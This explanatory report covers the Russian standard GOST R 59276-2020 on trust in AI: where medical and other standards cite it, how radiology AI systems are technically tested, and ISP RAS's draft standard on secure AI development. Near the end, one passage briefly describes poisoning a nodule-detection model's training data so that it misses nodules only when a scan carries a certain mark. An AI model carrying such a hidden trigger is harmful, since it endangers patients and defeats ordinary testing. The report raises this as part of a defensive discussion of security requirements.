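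HSE developed the 70-page PNST 836-2023 from ISO/IEC DTR 5469, a draft international technical report. GOST R 59276-2020 is one of its 19 normative references, most of which are established standards on industrial safety, road vehicles and information security. HSE probably added the reference to GOST R 59276-2020, since an international draft is unlikely to cite a Russian national standard. PNST 836-2023 most likely draws on the older standard for vocabulary, because that standard provides definitions and classifications, while other standards cover the numerical side of functional safety.

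PNST 836-2023 expires on 1 January 2027. Its catalogue entry lists no successor, and none was known as of early December 2026. Before the standard could become permanent, HSE would have to check the text against the final international report, because it worked from a draft. If PNST 836-2023 lapses, GOST R 59276-2020 will lose its only known citation outside medicine.

### Medicine

The other two citations both come from the Moscow Health Department's Centre for Diagnostics and Telemedicine. Ignatiev's slides of March 2024 include the centre's draft standard "Artificial intelligence systems in healthcare. Ethical aspects". The draft had four normative references: two standards on the ethical assessment of research and innovation, the standard on trust, and the companion standard that classifies AI systems. One provision required developers to involve medical specialists in building any system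 meant for those specialists to use.

The slides don't show which part of GOST R 59276-2020 the draft relies on. It is most likely the definition of trust, and an ethics standard could supply requirements that a hospital includes when it specifies the quality it needs.

There is no evidence that Rosstandart adopted the 2024 draft. AuntMinnieEurope's *Russia strives to implement AI standards* reports that nine standards on AI in healthcare took effect on 1 January 2025, but it mentions requirements, terminology and methods, not ethics. According to www1.ru (2026), GOST R 72484-2025 sets basic terms, separates medical devices from services such as chatbots, and lets users correct or challenge an AI system's result. That right would suit an ethics standard, but nothing connects this standard with the 2024 draft.

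The centre also wrote the main series on AI in clinical medicine, GOST R 59921. *Standardization in regulating artificial intelligence systems in Russian healthcare* (Zinchenko, Khoruzhaya and colleagues, 2021) calls incomplete trust among doctors and patients the biggest problem in introducing medical AI. It describes seven planned parts of the series, on subjects that include clinical trials, technical tests, data sets and systems that keep learning after release.

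Despite this motive, only part 7 of the series is confirmed to cite the standard on trust. That part, Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 59921.7-2022* (2022), sets general requirements for testing systems that analyse medical images. It cites GOST R 59276 without a year, so the reference should carry over to any new edition, whereas PNST 836-2023 cites the 2020 edition specifically. The series' opening document, Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 59921.0-2022* (2022), cites parts 1 to 6 and one outside standard. It is unconfirmed whether parts 1 to 6 cite the standard on trust.

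Two newer medical standards cover topics related to trust without citing GOST R 59276. Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71738-2024* (2024) sets out how to test whether radiology systems can cope with varied data, which is the problem the nodule program had with scanner B. It cites part 7, so its connection to GOST R 59276 is indirect. Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71737-2024* (2024), on risk management, covers the manufacturer's reputation and whether a system suits particular conditions of use. Both are good reasons to trust or distrust a product, but this standard cites neither part 7 nor GOST R 59276.

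### A technical test, step by step

The centre's testing guidelines, *Технические испытания систем искусственного интеллекта* (Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues, 2023), explain how an accredited laboratory should test AI systems for radiology, and they list GOST R 59276-2020 among their references. In the Eurasian Economic Union, AI software intended for medical tasks counts as a medical device, so its manufacturer has to register it, which requires technical tests followed by clinical trials.

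One of the guidelines' examples is a system that looks for signs of bleeding in CT scans of the brain. Its test would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer applies to the laboratory and submits its technical and user documentation. It also proposes a test programme that names the standards or technical characteristics it says the product meets.
2. The laboratory settles the programme and method. These specify what to measure, including processing time, repeatability (the same result on the same computer) and reproducibility (the same result on a different one). It also checks that its equipment is suitable and its staff are qualified.
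3. The manufacturer gives the laboratory the set of scans that it used earlier for its preliminary validation of the system, some with bleeding and some without. They must reflect the patients and conditions of use in the documentation, and none may come from the training data. The set may also include noisy scans, or scans spoiled by an equipment fault, to check robustness.
4. Laboratory staff install the system and learn to use it from the manufacturer's documents alone, as a hospital would.
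5. They review the documentation, run the system on the scans, and record the measurements and calculations.
6. They compare the results with the documentation and the applicable standards. The final report states whether the system conforms.

A system that passes goes on to clinical trials. According to Zinchenko and colleagues, the main measures in these trials include sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system detects), specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and how often its positive and negative results are right.

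The manufacturer largely sets the pass condition for the technical test. If the manufacturer claims in the documentation that its system detects 80% of bleeds, a system that detects 82% passes, whether or not that rate is good enough for an emergency department.

The amount of data matters too. Suppose the documentation promises 90% and the system finds 92 bleeds out of 100. It seems to pass, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 96%, so the true rate could be below the promise. For a result of 92% to rule that out at the same level of confidence, the number of scans with bleeding would have to be at least

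$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}}{0.92 - 0.90}\right)^2 \approx 864.$$

The guidelines require enough testing to reach a specified reliability but leave the figure to be set in the test programme. A laboratory that compared only the reported percentages would sometimes pass systems that do not meet the requirements.

The guidelines also include a sample method for checking conformity with GOST R 59276-2020, separate from the performance test. The corresponding methods for a standard on user documentation and one on medical software consist mainly of reading the manufacturer's documents. If the method for GOST R 59276-2020 is similar, a product could be found to conform before anyone had measured its accuracy.

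### Education and the wider set

The education standards do not cite GOST R 59276-2020. The closest in subject is Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 59900-2021* (2021), which sets requirements for control samples for testing AI in education. Its catalogue entry lists no normative references, and neither does the entry for Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 59899-2021* (2021), on adaptive learning products. Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 59897-2021* (2021), on educational data, cites only one standard, from the ISO 8000 series on data quality.

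The empty fields in the catalogue are probably accurate rather than an oversight, because the full text of Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 59896-2021* (2021), on teaching materials, has no section of normative references either. HSE developed all four of these standards and later cited GOST R 59276-2020 in PNST 836-2023, so it evidently had no objection to the standard on trust and didn't need it here.

Later standards seem to rely more on GOST R 59898-2021 for practical guidance. It covers the assessment of AI quality, including test programmes, expert groups and metrics, according to iot.ru (2022). Part 7 of the clinical series and the standard on varied radiology data cite it. So does Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71752-2024* (2024), which sets out what customers should put in a technical specification for AI and does not cite GOST R 59276. This makes sense, because someone writing a specification needs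 to know how to test a system more than how to define trust in it.

The set of standards around GOST R 59276-2020 has grown quickly but is well short of the 217 in the programme that Rosstandart approved in 2020. At the end of 2022 it had 68 documents, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee*. TC 164 had 54 more in draft, including 22 with test data sets. Ignatiev counted 76 national standards by March 2024, of which 43 were full and 33 preliminary. Among the series for particular industries, he counted 11 standards in clinical medicine and 10 in education.

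Healthcare as a whole had 21 national and preliminary standards by the end of 2024, according to *Implementation of artificial intelligence technologies in Russian healthcare*, a review covering 2018 onward. Zinchenko and colleagues described a plan for about 50 by 2027.

There is no confirmed total for 2026. Additions that year include GOST R 72514-2026, on assessing how AI systems affect individuals and social groups. According to the Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published* (2026), it took effect on 1 May, the same day as the transparency standard. The total can also fall, since nearly half the documents in the 2024 count were preliminary and may lapse.

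### Trust as security

The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS) approaches trust in AI from the perspective of software security. Its director, Arutyun Avetisyan, wrote in *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* (2024) that attempts to set standards for developing trusted AI had not yet succeeded. GOST R 59276-2020 had been in force for about three years by then, but he may not have had it in mind, because it classifies ways of ensuring trust and gives developers few instructions.

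Avetisyan generally equates trusted software with secure software, but in *Системное программирование и технологии создания доверенных систем* (2025) he makes an exception for AI, where cybersecurity is only part of the matter. The other part is social and includes the honesty of generative AI and its power to manipulate people. He cites a December 2024 poll in which 52% of respondents trusted AI, and argues that trust is not enough unless people know why they trust it. Clause 3.3 of the 2020 standard is weak on this point because it does not require people to know why.

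ISP RAS has turned the security part into a draft national standard, which Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026) presented in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* at a forum on 13 May 2026. The draft extends GOST R 56939-2024, the general standard on developing secure software. It comes from a different committee, TC 362 on information protection, which is linked to FSTEC, the state information security regulator.

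The draft adds two processes to the general standard, one for data sets and one for training. For data sets, developers must protect the systems that store and process the data, check the data for security problems and have annotators cross-check labels. Training must take place in a protected environment, with trusted machine learning frameworks and set quality measures. The draft also expands ordinary testing to include simulated attacks and a check of the model's quality. It applies to generative AI and software agents, so it avoids the uncertainty over general-purpose models that surrounds GOST R 59276-2020.

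The presentation refers to GOST R 56939-2024 and the AI life-cycle standard but does not mention GOST R 59276-2020. Whether the draft cites it is unconfirmed. The life-cycle standard, Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71539-2024* (2024), does not cite GOST R 59276-2020, since its only normative reference is the AI vocabulary. ISP RAS called its plan to have the draft adopted in 2026 optimistic, and there is no sign that Rosstandart has approved the draft.

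The two approaches mostly complement each other. An attacker who poisons the nodule program's training data could make it miss nodules only when a scan contains a certain mark. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal this, but secure handling of the data might prevent it. But a company could follow every security process and still sell a program that fails on scanner B. The draft does recommend tools for detecting inputs unlike the training data, though ISP RAS left such tools until late in its own work. By May 2026 its testing platform could check models for three kinds of attack, but the test for unfamiliar data was due in the third quarter.

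Security and quality requirements can conflict when protecting a model reduces its accuracy. For example, a developer may add random noise during training so that nobody can extract patients' data from the model. If that lowers the detection rate from 91% to 88%, the model no longer meets the hospital's 90% requirement. The draft's check of model quality should reveal the loss. Under GOST R 59276-2020, whoever sets the required quality has to choose between security and accuracy.

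The use of *доверие* ("trust") for AI systems also conflicts with the word's existing meaning in Russian information security, which is assurance that a product is secure. FSTEC certifies products against numbered levels of this assurance, and ISP RAS's cloud platform received a level 4 certificate in 2024. If a tender asked for *доверие* in an AI system, a bidder could therefore submit a security certificate instead of accuracy results.
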